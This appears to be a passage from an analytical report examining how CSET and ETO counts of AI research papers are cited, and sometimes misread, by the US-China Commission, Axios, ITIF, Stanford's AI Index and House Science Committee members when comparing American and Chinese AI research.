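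Corporate secrecy probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one. In a ranking of the top 20 organisations in generative AI research that ITIF cites, every company was American-owned, while all the Chinese entries were universities or research institutes. Some American companies have also become less open. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a House Science Committee staff briefing paper for a hearing, notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed. It is harder to tell which country's count is lowered more by military secrecy.

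### The US-China Commission

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, uses the data most directly. Its endnotes cite CSET's Country Activity Tracker as the source of three comparisons.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles | 359,415 | 575,258 |
| Citations to AI articles | 13,296,404 | 8,830,282 |
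| AI articles with foreign co-authors | 132,672 | 114,333 |

The Commission called the number of papers "a flawed metric at best" and suggested that citations and international collaboration may be better indicators. It described the United States as still the global leader on both measures, despite China's larger output.

The Commission gave the dates when it consulted the tracker, but not the years the totals cover. The years matter because China leads in total citations in the current Almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024. The Commission's count of American articles is 37 percent higher than the Almanac's, so it probably covers a longer period, which would favor the United States because American papers are older on average. The Commission also left out CSET's warnings about language and unpublished research.

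Total citations are also an odd replacement for the number of papers, because they rise as a country publishes more. The Commission's totals work out to about 37 citations per American article and 15 per Chinese one, which would have supported its argument better. But the Commission also did not mention CSET's finding that China had overtaken the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2016.

The Commission distrusted paper counts partly because of misconduct. It reported that China has the world's highest retraction rate, at more than 20 per 10,000 papers. At 20 per 10,000, China would lose only about 1,150 of its 575,258 AI articles, far too few to change the comparison. But journals do not retract every fraudulent or worthless paper, so the real problem could be much larger.

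The Commission gives research output one paragraph in a long discussion of AI that is mostly about chips, computing power, models and data. In the same chapter, it recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It does not connect the publication counts to this recommendation in the paragraph on research, so there is no evidence that the counts led to it.

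### A CSET analyst's testimony

The Commission also heard publication data from a CSET employee. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Dohmen (2025) described the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the world's leading research institution by number of highly cited papers. Her figures covered all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, not just AI.

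Dohmen kept more of the detail than the Commission had. She defined highly cited papers as those in the top 10 percent of their field in a given year, and reported that the academy's output of them had more than doubled between 2012 and 2022. She called such data "an imperfect proxy for impact", but took the increase as a sign that China's research was growing and improving.

Dohmen combined these figures with evidence about the academy's spin-off companies and its influence on government policy. She concluded that China's capacity for innovation "should not be underestimated", even though its state-led system was often inefficient. She testified in a personal capacity, not on behalf of CSET.

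### The Axios headline

On 3 May 2024, Axios' technology newsletter *AI+* published new ETO findings that CSET had shared with it first. The item opened with the finding that China was a top producer of research in more than half of AI's "hottest fields".

The research clusters Axios called "hottest" were apparently the 20 large, fast-growing clusters from ETO's Map of Science. Axios did not explain the selection, so readers could easily have taken "hottest" to mean most important. In its own post, ETO did not name the leading country for each cluster.

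In its summary of AI research as a whole, ETO said in a single sentence that China led in output but the United States led among highly cited articles. Axios separated the two results, mentioning the American lead further down, under "Yes, but", without giving the margin or the citation cutoff. It put the warning that the data covered only research in English at the very end.

Both of Axios's claims fit ETO's data. One was about the number of papers in a few narrow fields, and the other was about citations across all of AI. Someone who stopped after the opening would have learned only that China was ahead.

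Axios also reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had more highly cited AI papers than any other organisation, followed by Google, Tsinghua University, Stanford and MIT. The academy's size gives it a large advantage over a single university in any count of papers, so its rank is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. According to Dohmen, the academy oversees 115 research institutes and employs more than 60,000 researchers.

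CSET's notice about the Axios story was more one-sided than the story itself. CSET wrote that China had "surpassed" the United States in most of these fields, and did not mention the American lead in highly cited papers. "Surpassed" also suggests that China had been behind, but Axios had reported only the current ranking.

### ITIF's report on Chinese AI

Three months later, ITIF described the "dominant narrative" about Chinese AI research in nearly the same words as Axios: China published the most papers, but their quality lagged. Axios had also reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences led in highly cited papers, which complicates the narrative. ITIF left that result out and largely accepted the narrative, except on generative AI, where China and the United States published about equally.

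According to the South China Morning Post, ITIF cited CSET for counts of more than 234,000 Chinese and 172,600 American AI papers from 2017 to 2022. Both counts are about a fifth lower than those implied by ETO's published shares for the same years. The ratio between the countries is almost the same in both sources, so ITIF may have used a different version of the data.

ITIF did not mention the missing Chinese-language papers in its discussion of research, but it followed CSET's advice to consider other evidence, including patents, talent and computing infrastructure. It mainly argued that American restrictions were unlikely to hold China back, and that the United States should invest more in research and adopt AI faster. The paper counts were a small part of the case, which also relied on test results showing Chinese language models catching up with American ones.

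The origin of the numbers became less clear as other outlets repeated them. *China ‘Closing Gap’ With West In AI*, a press article reposted by the think tank ITIF, presents the counts as results of ITIF's own study. It still notes that American papers received more citations.

### Stanford's AI Index

CSET's data may also have reached Congress through Stanford's AI Index. The index now uses OpenAlex for its paper counts, but earlier editions used CSET data. These probably included the 2023 edition, which the House Science Committee quoted at its hearing on AI that June.

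House Science Committee staff reported in their briefing paper that nine of the ten universities with the most AI papers in 2021 were Chinese, and that Chinese papers received 22 percent of citations and American papers 24 percent. They cited the AI Index for these figures and did not mention CSET in connection with them.

Frank Lucas, chairman of the House Science Committee, used both findings in his opening statement, printed in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He left out the year and the percentages, and attributed the findings to "a recent study by Stanford University". He took them as evidence that the gap in research quality was shrinking, and called for "strategic investments" and a stronger AI workforce.

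The figures do not support his point about quality. One pair of percentages cannot show that a gap is shrinking without an earlier pair for comparison. If China published more papers but received slightly fewer citations, its average paper was still cited less than the average American one.

Lucas pointed to a near tie in citations to warn that China was catching up. The US-China Commission later cited a large American lead in citations as evidence that the United States was still ahead. Both could be right if Lucas's percentages covered only recent papers, because a total built up over many years changes slowly even when the two countries' newest papers receive nearly equal citations.

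### Early warning or a score in a race?

Supporters of using publication data can point out that research often comes before products, so a rise in good papers may be an early sign of growing capacity. ETO's count of computer chip research is an example. Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* covered it in March 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with R1, a low-cost AI model that seemed about as capable as some leading American ones.

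ETO found that researchers at Chinese institutions published twice as many papers on chip design and manufacturing as their American counterparts between 2018 and 2023. Half of the top-cited papers had Chinese authors, and 22 percent had American authors. An ETO analyst told *Nature* that the findings were "showing us where things are headed". If China can turn this research into better chips, American export controls will be less effective.

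But the same example shows that paper counts alone can't establish which country is ahead. China was publishing far more chip research, yet Semafor added that the findings did not necessarily mean it was ahead in chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report had cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the global leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data.

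The value of the early warning depends on how often a lead in research becomes a lead in technology. The Commission reported that China had struggled to turn its research into major innovations and economic benefits, and cited a study that found China slow to spread AI advances through universities and industry. A better test would be to check whether Chinese companies later caught up in the fields where China moved ahead in highly cited papers ten years ago.

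Secrecy also makes the warning less reliable. When a company stops publishing because its research has become commercially valuable, its country's paper count falls even though its technology may be improving. Someone who used the count to judge who is ahead would think the country was falling behind.
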